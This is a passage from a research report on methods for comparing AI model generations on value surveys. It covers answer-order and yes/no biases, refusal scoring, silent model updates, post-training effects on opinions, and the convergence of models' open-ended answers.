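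Choosing among models raises the same problem. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 47 text-generating models answer a workplace survey in the role of 100 real Lithuanian employees, and scored how closely the results resembled the real data. They point out that the best score is probably too high because it is the highest of 47 noisy estimates. For the same reason, a release that researchers choose because it set a record will tend to look better than its successor.

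### False narrowing

Noise also inflates the spread between models, and averaging several runs removes some of it:

observed variance = true variance + error variance / number of runs

If the true variance between models and the error variance of a single run are both 1, scores from one run per model have an observed variance of 2.0, and scores averaged over ten runs have a variance of 1.1. A study that ran the older models once and the newer ones ten times would find 45% less variance among the newer ones, even though the true variance was the same in both generations. This could easily happen if researchers took the old scores from a published table and ran only the new models themselves.

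Extra runs reduce only sampling noise. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) separates this noise from the systematic effects of wording and answer order, which stay the same however often the question is repeated. Ten runs of a slanted question give a precise but biased result, so a study also needs several wordings.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, sent three models identical prompts days to weeks apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8% and GPT-5.6-Luna 85.6%. Chance alone could explain Luna's lower figure, since a model that gives its preferred answer to every question 92% of the time would repeat its answer about that often. Many of Luna's individual answers changed, but they changed in both directions, so its average position across the dilemmas moved by less than 0.001 on a scale from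 −1 to 1.

### Order, labels and yes-saying

Some errors come from the form of the question. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey and found that every model had a substantial bias involving the label "A". In many small models, this bias almost completely determined the answer. GPT-2 could appear to represent mostly women or mostly men, depending on the order of two options.

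The usual correction is to ask the question with its options in every possible order and average the results. Suppose a model picks option A 90% of the time, whatever that option says. It looks strongly honest when option A is telling the truth and strongly dishonest when option A is lying, but the average is exactly 50%. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made this correction, the answers moved towards an even split among the options, whatever the model's size. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question.

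An even split after correction can therefore mean either that the model has no opinion and was only following the letters, or that it is torn and chooses at random in both orders. Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting each order separately. They also have to apply the same correction to every generation, because comparing uncorrected old scores with corrected new ones would show a drift towards the middle that came only from the correction.

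Huang's study uses a simple calculation to separate a model's opinion from its answering habits. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the model supports an action when supporting it means answering "yes", and *p*₂ the probability when supporting it means answering "no". Then

stance = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

bias = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Stance and bias both run from −1 to 1. A model with *p*₁ = 90% and *p*₂ = 30% has a stance of 0.2 and a bias of 0.6. A survey that used only the first wording would show 90% support from a model that only slightly favours the action.

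Huang applied this approach to 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, several of them at more than one reasoning setting. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91. Most of this (−0.70) was towards the word "no", and the rest was towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased at −0.08. But when neutral letters replaced "yes" and "no", it showed a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question. That result depends on how the questions are reversed, because a second method gave only 0.13, with a margin of error that included zero.

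Neither release date nor model size explained which biases a model had, so researchers can't subtract a standard correction for each generation. The biases also appeared mainly on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided. If a new model has firmer preferences, its answers will therefore depend less on the wording, even if the underlying bias is the same.

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for it in models from before 2025 and instead found a preference for "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Huang, Lu and Cai found the same preference in all 48 combinations of eight newer models and six languages. On average, a judgement such as "wrong" received 22 percentage points less support when the question named it than when the question named its opposite.

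Balanced questionnaires, which state half of their items in reverse, can make a model that tends to agree with every statement look mild. If a model gives 4 out of 5 to both "I welcome new ideas" and "I resist new ideas", the second score is reversed to 2 and the average is 3, the midpoint. Something close to this happened in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, which also covered models that return a probability for each point on a scale instead of text. One of these, Microsoft-Decision-1, averaged 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", compared with 1.86 for people, and it treated most negated statements as if they were positive.

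### Refusals scored as midpoints

A model that refuses to answer a question has no score for it, and some researchers may enter the midpoint of the scale instead. Suppose an old model answers 5 out of 5 in 90 of 100 runs and refuses in the other 10, while its successor answers 5 in 50 runs and refuses in 50. If refusals are scored as 3, the average falls from 4.8 to 4.0. The opinion seems to have softened, even though both models gave a 5 every time they answered.

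Leaving refusals out is also a problem, because it hides a change that users would notice. Huang and colleagues excluded replies that took no position, supported both sides or added conditions. This left 85% of the free-sentence replies but 99% of the replies in which the model chose a lettered statement, so the two formats cover different shares of the model's behaviour. Studies should report the share of refusals as a separate result and break it down by question, because refusals cluster on particular questions. In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request about two veterinary cases and none about the 18 main dilemmas, while GPT-5.6-Luna answered all 20.

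### When the model changes but its name does not

Comparing generations assumes that a model's name always refers to the same model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a case where this assumption may not have held. GPT-4o judged another model's answers, and that model gradually favoured the answering strategies GPT-4o preferred. Liu measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. In May 2026 all eight runs showed a strong effect, averaging 1.18, but in June all eight showed exactly zero under the same dated version name.

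Eight runs per month is a small sample, but the two sets of results differ by more than ordinary noise can explain. The cause is much less certain. Liu infers that OpenAI updated the model without announcing it, but both sets of requests went through a third-party proxy, and a re-run through another reseller on 27 June found the strong effect again. A fault at the proxy, or a different model served under the same name, would explain these results at least as well.

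The supplement to Huang's study describes another case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently after seven weeks although its name had not changed. It also shows that the Claude command-line program, which sends prompts to the model, added about 500 characters of its own to each request even at its minimum setting. An update to such a program could therefore change a model's answers even if the model stayed the same.

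### Steps between releases

Models with downloadable weights avoid some of these problems, but two or three releases are still weak evidence of a trend. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to complete a different one as that person. They checked whether the simulated answers to the two questionnaires were related in the same way as in a panel of 2,058 people. They tested three successive Llama releases from Meta, all with 70 billion parameters, on 14 pairs of questionnaires.

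| Release | Pairs with the right direction | Average error in the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 13 of 14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 13 of 14 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10 of 14 | 0.40 |

A study would have reported progress from the first two releases but decline from the last two. The drop in the middle column comes from only three pairs. Another model, Qwen 3.8, got the direction right for 83% of a larger set of 139 pairs but only 71% of these 14, so the score depends heavily on which pairs are used. Lee and Wang treat the exact ranking as only indicative. Their test measures how well a model imitates people, not what it values by default, but value profiles could easily be just as uneven from one release to the next.

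### A minimum design

Researchers comparing generations should fix their questions in advance and give every model the same set. They should ask each question in both directions and with the options in different orders. They should also retest the old models alongside the new ones, using the same software, number of runs, temperature and reasoning settings. Running the old model twice also shows how much results can be expected to differ when the model and the test stay the same.

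Comparisons between generations need models of the same size, because size can change the result within a single generation. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) measured a yes-saying effect of +1.9 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and −11.9 for Llama 2 with 13 billion. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the newest release resembled people less than its predecessor did in eight of ten product lines, which chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. Three of those lines had also changed size class. Without those three, the newest release resembled people less in five of the six lines whose scores changed, which chance would produce about 22% of the time.

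The spread needs error bars as much as the mean does. For bell-shaped scores, the standard error of a standard deviation is roughly this fraction of its value:

1 / √(2(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of independent scores. With ten models per generation the fraction is 24%, so a real narrowing of 20% could easily go unnoticed. Extra runs help much less than extra models or questions. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but based the margins of error on at most 18 dilemmas, because repeated answers to the same dilemma don't count as new dilemmas.

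Finally, researchers should write down which measurements they expect to rise or fall, and by how much, before they see the new model's answers. If they make ten comparisons and nothing has changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test for significance. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, the newer models' answers varied about 46% as much as people's, compared with 56% for the older models. That difference looked significant on its own (*p* = 0.01), but it was not significant after correcting for the ten comparisons in the study.

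Huang used Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the original dilemmas to predict its biases on ten new ones, and locked the predictions before decoding the model's yes-or-no answers. The predicted average pull towards "no" was 0.44, and the observed pull was 0.49. However, the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, and reusing the old average would have predicted the effect of printed order more accurately.

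## Do newer models' answers to value surveys move towards the middle?

To tell whether a model's values have moved, researchers first have to condense its many survey answers into a value profile of a few scores. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) starts from 242 items in the World Values Survey, which researchers have used since 1981 to compare people's beliefs in about 100 countries. Each item counts for or against one or more of ten values, such as tradition, security and self-direction, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The score for an answer is the average of the points on the answer scale, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so 70% on a 4 and 30% on a 3 counts as 3.7. For each value, the paper adds the scores of the items that count for it and subtracts the scores of those that count against it, which gives a profile of ten numbers.

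The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map is a better-known profile with only two numbers. It shows each country as a point, the average of its respondents. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), the map uses ten indicators from the survey, including trust in other people, national pride, the importance of God and views on abortion. Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales behind many correlated answers, reduces these indicators to two scales. One runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put tolerance and personal freedom first. The other runs from traditional to secular values. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the two scales explain about 71% of the variance between societies, and that results from successive rounds of the survey correlate above 0.9.

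### Distance, spread and contrast

Comparing profiles involves three quantities. *Distance* is how far the models are from the human average, *spread* is how far they are from each other, and *contrast* is the gap between a model's highest and lowest values.

Suppose a survey scores care and loyalty from 0 to 4, and people average 3 for care and 2 for loyalty. An old generation has two models, one scoring 3 for care and 3 for loyalty, the other 4 and 1. The table shows three ways their successors could end up with identical scores.

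| Generation | Care, loyalty | Average distance from people | Gap between the models | Average contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3, 3 and 4, 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| New, both strongly for care | 4, 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 3 |
| New, both at the scale's midpoint | 2, 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| New, both at the human average | 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gap between the models disappears in all three cases. If both models' answers end up strongly favoring care, they have converged without moving towards the middle, because they match each other but are further from people's answers than before.

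Under the blandness reading, spread and contrast should fall. Distance should fall too only if "the middle" means average human opinion, since a model that answers everything with the midpoint can be some way from what people think. Under the systematization reading, contrast should rise as a few values gain weight at the expense of the rest, and distance will usually rise with it. Spread could rise or fall, depending on whether models settle on the same principle.

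Distance and spread are also linked by arithmetic:

average squared distance from people = (distance of the group's centre from people)² + average squared distance from that centre

For the old generation this is 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5. If the two models merged at their centre (3.5 for care, 2 for loyalty), their average distance from people would fall from 1.2 to 0.5, even though their centre had not moved. Studies should therefore report the position of the centre separately.

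A model's scores can also become more alike without moving towards the middle of the scale. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The original models scored higher on care and fairness than on authority and purity. After fine-tuning on insecure code, most models' scores became more alike because the low ones rose towards the top of the scale. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then scored high on nearly every foundation, while Qwen3.5 kept a lower score for purity.

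### Twenty-five models on the cultural map

In June 2026 The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 leading models in English and placed them on the survey's cultural map. All but one fell in the self-expression half, according to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash scored higher on self-expression than Sweden, the highest-scoring country. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* reports that, on the traditional–secular axis, a DeepSeek model was the most secular and OpenAI's GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country. The one model outside the self-expression half was Talkie, which was trained only on texts from before 1931. It was more traditional than the other models but less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa.

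This is far from the human average, which counts against the idea that models have drifted towards what most people think. But "beyond Sweden" is less extreme than it sounds, because a country's point is an average and many individual Swedes are also beyond it. The models have the profile of a secular and tolerant person, which some real people may share.

The models were also spread far apart, which surprised the investor Tunguz, who wrote about the chart. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had almost the same position, though they come from companies on different continents. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same company, were at opposite ends of the secular axis. Il Post reports that a third DeepSeek model, V3.2, stood out from the other Chinese models for its conservative answers on topics such as abortion and gay marriage.

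DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so its lineage crossed most of the models' range in under a year and a half, whereas countries hardly change position between survey rounds that are years apart. The two DeepSeek models are not good evidence of a trend, because they differ in more than their dates. R1 was built for long reasoning, and "Flash" usually marks a smaller, faster model. The map also depends on very few answers. If five indicators counted equally towards one axis, reversing a single answer from one extreme to the other would move a model by a fifth of that axis. Some indicators, such as happiness and signing petitions, barely apply to a language model. The pair does show that a lineage's position can change sharply between models, which neither reading predicts.

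The same developers' chatbots can look much milder when they write freely. Il Post describes a Washington Post test on American political questions in which Google's models gave two-sided answers more than 90% of the time. Il Post's reporters asked five chatbots how worrying the links between the Italian prime minister's party and post-fascism were, and all five summarized the debate without taking a side. On a follow-up question, only Mistral's gave a firm answer. A developer could train a model to give balanced answers in free text without changing its questionnaire answers much.

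### Is the world safe?

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested eight models from six developers on the Primals Inventory, an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing (full of things worth exploring) and alive (animate and intentional). These are beliefs rather than values, and more basic than political opinions, but distance, spread and contrast can be measured in the same way. Each model answered every item ten times, in separate requests, and the human scores came from 5,171 adults.

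The models scored below the human average on all four scales. On its own, this could be a sign of blandness, because the human averages are above the scale's midpoint of 2.5, so a model that always answered 2.5 would also score below them.

| Scale (0 to 5) | Human average | Human standard deviation | Human average above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.35 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Safe | 2.88 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
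| Enticing | 3.83 | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| Alive | 3.01 | 1.15 | 0.51 |

The models came closest to people on Enticing and differed most on Alive. A general pull towards the midpoint would have produced the largest gap on Enticing, where people are furthest from the midpoint, and the smallest on Safe. The models' answers therefore reflect a particular picture of the world, as a place with plenty to explore but no intentions behind it.

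The models were also less spread out than people, partly because each model's score averages ten sittings, while each person's comes from one. Using a single sitting per model would make the models look up to about 1.4 times as spread out, because each model varied less between sittings than the models varied from each other. The estimate of spread is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 27%, because there are only eight models, and they are not independent, since many share training data. The averages are more reliable, since paraphrasing all 18 items changed the scores by only 0.15 points on average.

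Not every model fitted the pattern. Claude Opus 5, one of the two most advanced models in the sample, scored close to the human average on Good, Safe and Enticing. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not stand out from the rest.

A second survey of 42 questions about human nature, truth, morality and society offered 119 possible positions. The eight models agreed completely on 53 of these, meaning that either all eight chose the position in every run or none ever did. Some of the shared answers are compromises, such as that people are both rational and irrational, or that biology and environment both shape them. Others are strong claims, such as that the political order is unjust, so models can agree on positions that aren't moderate.

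### Before and after post-training

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the Primals Inventory to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. The earlier version scored within the human range on Good, Safe and Alive, and just below it on Enticing. The post-trained version scored significantly lower on Good, Safe and Alive, which put it below the human range and close to the eight other models. Its Enticing score did not change significantly.

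If the human range means one standard deviation either side of the average, as in the paper's charts, the post-trained model scored below 1.97 on Safe and below 1.86 on Alive, both well under the midpoint. So the model leans towards disagreeing that the world is safe or alive, which goes beyond a loss of optimism. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model which learns to anticipate harm in many kinds of requests may come to represent the world as more dangerous. This is plausible, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

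The earlier version's resemblance to people may also be partly accidental. A model that picked its answers at random would average 2.5, inside the human range for Safe and Alive and just outside it for Good. The earlier version's answers varied more from run to run, and it received the questions as a plain transcript because it had no chat format. It may have had weak opinions rather than humanlike ones, in which case post-training made its opinions firmer.

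Developers can also change a model's answers without retraining it, by changing the instructions that precede a conversation. The researchers gave models four one-sentence identities. On the Primals Inventory, telling a model that it was an AI agent or a philosopher had no effect, and telling it "You are a tax accountant" had only a small one. Models told that they were a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes rated the world as slightly less good and safe, but more alive, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to play this part. A longer prompt, 171 words about mindfulness and boundless care, raised Safe and Alive by roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The short identities had more effect on the second, broader survey. The philosopher prompt moved answers towards the view that reality is spiritual, the accountant prompt moved them towards respect for hierarchy, and the tax evasion prompt changed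 the most answers. A short role description is therefore unlikely to explain a difference between two releases on the Primals Inventory, but it could explain one on the broader survey.

### What post-training does to a mixture of opinions

A controlled experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, helps to explain how post-training can move a profile away from the middle. They took American survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Their agreement score is

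agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

Every training method tested amplified the majority on questions that the training data covered. If a model only reproduced its training mixture, 70% Democratic answers would give an agreement of 0.7, and amplification pushes it higher. The methods were supervised fine-tuning alone and in combinations with DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. The effect was weakest when GRPO came last, and it also nearly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

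Amplification is a form of sharpening, because a modest majority in the data becomes a larger one in the model. It can happen even if nobody prefers extreme answers. But on questions outside the training data, the models moved less, and the effect levelled off once one group's share passed about 70%. If each model's answers trained the next, a lean could grow over the generations on familiar questions and stay limited on new ones, but the experiment did not test this.

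With an even mixture, agreement stayed close to 0.5. An average like this can come from moderate answers or from firm answers on opposite sides that cancel out. The second probably happened after DPO, which made models confident in their answers whatever the mixture. This is a good reason to report contrast and the answers to individual questions alongside any average.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether later training could undo a preference. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture restored balance from any starting point. DPO on an even mixture left the preference almost unchanged, and in some sequences with GRPO, no mixture restored balance. An old lean can therefore persist in a new release if the developer builds on the old weights. Repetition also made preferences harder to change. An "override" intervention, which acts on a model while it answers, flipped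 58% of answers in models that were neutral after both stages of training, 10% in models that went from neutral to Republican, and 2% in models that were Republican after both stages. Student models also picked up their teacher's lean from training data that contained no opinion questions.

### The same survey, release after release

Most studies so far compare models at one point in time or at two stages of training. A few have given the same survey to several releases, with mixed results.

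*Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, the earliest of these studies, found a move towards the middle. It tested the version of 1 March 2023 and compared the scores with published results for the version of 9 January. On one quiz the score went from 75% left-wing to 16.9%, and on another from about 30% left-wing to 2.8% right-wing. Different researchers had tested the earlier version, which was no longer available to run again, so the change may not be real. If it is, it was probably deliberate, because OpenAI was trying to reduce political bias at the time. A larger study, reported by Euronews (2025), put the 62 questions of the Political Compass Test to several GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models more than 3,000 times each. The answers shifted to the right over time but stayed in the libertarian left quarter of the chart.

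Models' moral judgements, by contrast, seem to have moved away from the human average. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared how 21 models from six developers and a representative sample of Americans rated 116 short scenes, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). In one scene, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a play, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year. On average, the models judged cruelty, unfairness and coercion more harshly than the Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity more leniently. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller and earlier ones, in these same directions.

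Here distance grows, and so does the contrast between the two groups of foundations relative to people's ratings. Most models also gave scores of about zero to mere breaches of custom, such as refusing to replace a rotary phone, whereas a mild rater would have used the middle of the scale more. This fits the systematization reading better than the blandness reading. It doesn't show that one principle has taken over, because a model can rate cruelty more harshly and disloyalty less harshly without deriving either rating from a more basic principle. Kirgis suggests a narrower explanation, that models are lenient about disloyalty because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for. The sample also mixes release date with size. For instance, Anthropic's four models include Claude 3 Opus, a large early model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small later one.

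The most recent comparison comes from the Lithuanian workplace survey by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė. In most of the ten product lines it covers, the newest release gave answers less like people's than its predecessor did. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1. The last column compares the newest release with the newest one in the researchers' earlier audit (3.5 Flash for Gemini).

| Product line | Similarity to people, oldest release first | Change (95% interval) |
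|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.7: 0.79; 4.8: 0.74; 5.5: 0.61 | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.07) |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.6: 0.59; 5: 0.74; 5.5: 0.73 | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.07) |
| OpenAI flagship | GPT-5.4: 0.61; GPT-5.5: 0.61; GPT-6.1 Sol: 0.51 | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) |
| Gemini Flash | 3: 0.70; 3.5: 0.74; 3.6: 0.64; 3.8: 0.71 | −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.05) |
| GLM | 5.1: 0.71; 5.2: 0.64; 5.3: 0.70 | +0.06 (0.00 to 0.12) |

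The score fell by more than the noise in five of the ten model lines, and rose by more than the noise in none. Most of the fall for Claude Opus came from one unstable part of the score, an indirect effect of attitudes on job performance. Without that part, the Claude Opus fall shrinks to 0.02, while OpenAI's stays at 0.10. Some updates barely change the answers. Decider v1.1 27B, which returns probabilities, gave the same rounded answers as Decider v1 27B 98% of the time.

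The models' answers look bland. People chose the ends of the scale 27% of the time and the midpoint 21% of the time, while the typical text-generating model chose the ends 3% of the time and the midpoint 38%. Newer models chose the ends less often than older ones (2% against 4%), though that difference could be due to chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suspect that post-training favours moderate answers, but did not test this.

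The simulated employees gave mild answers, but their answers followed a simpler pattern than real people's. In the typical text-generating model, the strongest single factor explained 49% of the variation between simulated employees, compared with 28% between real ones. This means the effective number of dimensions is at most about four for the simulated employees and 13 for the real ones. In this survey, then, the blandness reading fits the scores, and the systematization reading fits the way the answers vary together. The researchers did not report whether this simplicity has grown from release to release, and how a model simulates Lithuanian employees is only indirect evidence about its own values.

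### How few datasets are longitudinal

Very few researchers have repeated the same survey on the same line of models as new versions came out. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* that most studies test a single version once. Their case study follows political bias in GPT models. *Changing Tunes* tracks how models from three major developers answer political questions over time, using questions based on real changes in regulation. Both studies concern politics, which is only a small part of a model's values.

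Studies of broader values mostly measure models at a single point in time. In 2024, *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* gave a Schwartz questionnaire ten times each to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard, and compared the results with 53,472 people in 49 countries. This would be a good baseline for a repeat, but developers withdraw old models. One of the eight models in the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, Qwen3 235B, went out of service before the researchers had finished testing it. The longest product line in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's comparison has four releases. Models with downloadable weights offer the best chance of a longer series, because researchers can still run the old releases.

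## Are newer models more like each other, or only more like themselves?

Researchers have tracked values across only a few model lineages, but they have tested many more releases on everyday open-ended requests, such as naming a tree or writing a metaphor. Several of these studies test whether models are becoming more alike, which can mean either that a single model repeats itself more or that different models give the same answers more often. One can increase while the other decreases.

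### Repetition and resemblance

Suppose we ask two models many times to name the most important virtue. The *within-model distance* is the chance that two answers from the same model differ. The *between-model distance* is the chance that an answer from one model differs from an answer from the other. A pooled measure combines all the answers, regardless of which model gave them.

| Generation | Within-model | Between-model | Pooled |
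|---|---|---|---|
| Old: both models say "honesty" half the time and "courage" half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New, common centre: both always say "honesty" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New, separate characters: one always says "honesty", the other "courage" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Measuring only repetition would not distinguish the two new generations, and measuring only the pool would show no change in the last row, even though each model there has lost all its variety.

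A simple formula connects the two distances:

between-model distance = average within-model distance + gap between the models

The gap depends on how far apart the models' answer probabilities are, and it is zero if those probabilities are the same. In the old generation, all of the between-model distance comes from each model's own variation. So if every model becomes more repetitive, the between-model distance will fall even if the gap stays the same.

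As with the spread of survey profiles, the blandness reading predicts a shrinking gap, while the systematization reading allows either direction. A growing gap would be evidence against convergence on a common centre, but copying errors could also produce it. If each lineage learned only from its own earlier outputs, its outputs would become less varied, but random drift would on average offset that loss and leave the between-model distance unchanged. A rise in the between-model distance itself needs another cause, such as developers making different choices in post-training.

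### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that models give answers similar both to their own other answers and to those of other models. They collected 26,000 real requests that allow many good answers, and had 25 models each answer some of them 50 times. They then compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. This list can be treated as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is 1 if their arrows point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.

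A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river, though Jiang and colleagues also saw a smaller group of answers comparing it to a weaver.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request would be even if they expressed different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this with pairs of answers such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original study,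 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under one sampling method. That is still an effect, but it is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, whereas it is hundreds of times the rate for unrelated requests.

The re-examination also rejects the claim that the time metaphors form two groups. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90% compared time to a river, about 5% to a thief and 3% to weaving, and dozens of other comparisons appeared once or a few times. Average similarity is a poor test for tail loss because a score of 0.8 could come either from this pattern, one dominant idea with a long tail, or from endless rewordings of a single idea.

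Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but left the answers out because they suspected language models had written most of them.

In their experiments with prompts, telling models that they were a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective number of dimensions of the pooled embeddings from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. More varied wording can evidently look like more varied thinking, so a count of a model's values should use its choices, not the text of its explanations.

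### A census of one-word answers

Comparing one-word answers avoids the problems of embeddings, because two answers either match or they don't. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, and "hammer" 95% of those about tools. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

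Parikh scores each answer by its *surprisal*, which is high if other models rarely give it:

surprisal = −log₂[(*k* + 1) / (*N* + *V*)]

Here *k* is the number of times other models gave the answer, *N* is the total number of their answers, and *V* is the number of different answers in the category. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers naming ten kinds of tree, including "oak" 790 times and "maple" 20 times. "Oak" then scores 0.09 bits and "maple" 5.3. "Ginkgo", which no other model named, scores 9.7. A model that says "oak" seven times and "maple" once averages 0.74 bits. Each extra bit means an answer is half as likely to come from the other models.

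Across all 96 prompts, average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers were ones that no other model gave. Heavily post-trained assistants from large developers had the lowest scores.

The census can also be compared, imperfectly, with a study in which US undergraduates listed examples of various categories in about 2004. In the 20 categories that overlap, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, but only 36% of the students' first answers. Only 31% of students named "oak" as their first tree. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14% of students but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. This resembles tail loss, except that "orange" wasn't a rare answer among the students. A broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers than the students did.

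### Six lineages

Parikh tracked surprisal across 58 models in six developers' lineages. Surprisal relative to each lineage's average fell with release order (rank correlation −0.27, *p* = 0.042). But release order mixes large and small models. When Parikh compared flagships only with flagships and small models only with small ones, the correlation weakened to −0.12 (*p* = 0.42), which is no evidence of a general trend. Parikh inferred size from product names such as "mini" and "Flash", because developers often don't publish model sizes.

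The lineages themselves differ a lot.

| Lineage | Surprisal of selected releases, in bits | Correlation with release order, similar sizes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5: 2.06; GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 | −0.47 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11; 3.6 Flash: 1.13 | −0.89 (Flash models) |
| Grok | 4.20: 1.82; 4.5: 1.17; 4.7: 1.20 | −0.60 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B: 1.98; later releases: 1.20 to 1.57 | −0.70 (flagships) |
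| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29; Opus 4.5: 1.00; Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 | +0.40 (flagships) |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324: 1.61; V3.2: 3.23; V4 Pro: 1.81 | No steady direction |

Four lineages became more conventional. Claude did too until its fifth generation, when Fable 5 (1.76), Opus 5 (1.67) and Sonnet 5.5 moved away from the common answers. The reversal was uneven, since Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 scored only 1.19 to 1.35. Leaving Claude out strengthens the size-controlled correlation to −0.40 (*p* = 0.014), but Parikh chose to exclude it after seeing the data, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule.

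Newer models could also look conventional just because the census contains so many of them. To check this, Parikh scored models against groups with equal numbers of models from three periods, and the ranking barely changed.

### Stable habits and wide sampling

A model can score high on surprisal because its default answers are unusual or because it samples widely. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs, so its unusual answers are stable defaults. WizardLM-2, an older community-tuned model, scored higher overall because it sampled widely, but its most probable answers were ordinary. At a temperature of 0, where software always takes the most probable token, its surprisal fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest of any model in that test.

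Only Fable 5's pattern looks like a separate character. WizardLM-2's is closer to the loosely held opinions of the early model imagined at the start of this report. Across the census, surprisal rises with the number of different answers a model gives (a correlation of 0.85), so a falling score may mostly reflect growing repetition. To control for this, Parikh also scored each model's most frequent answer alone. On that measure, Fable 5 stayed high at 1.81 bits, compared with 1.08 for Claude Sonnet 5, while WizardLM-2 dropped to 1.95.

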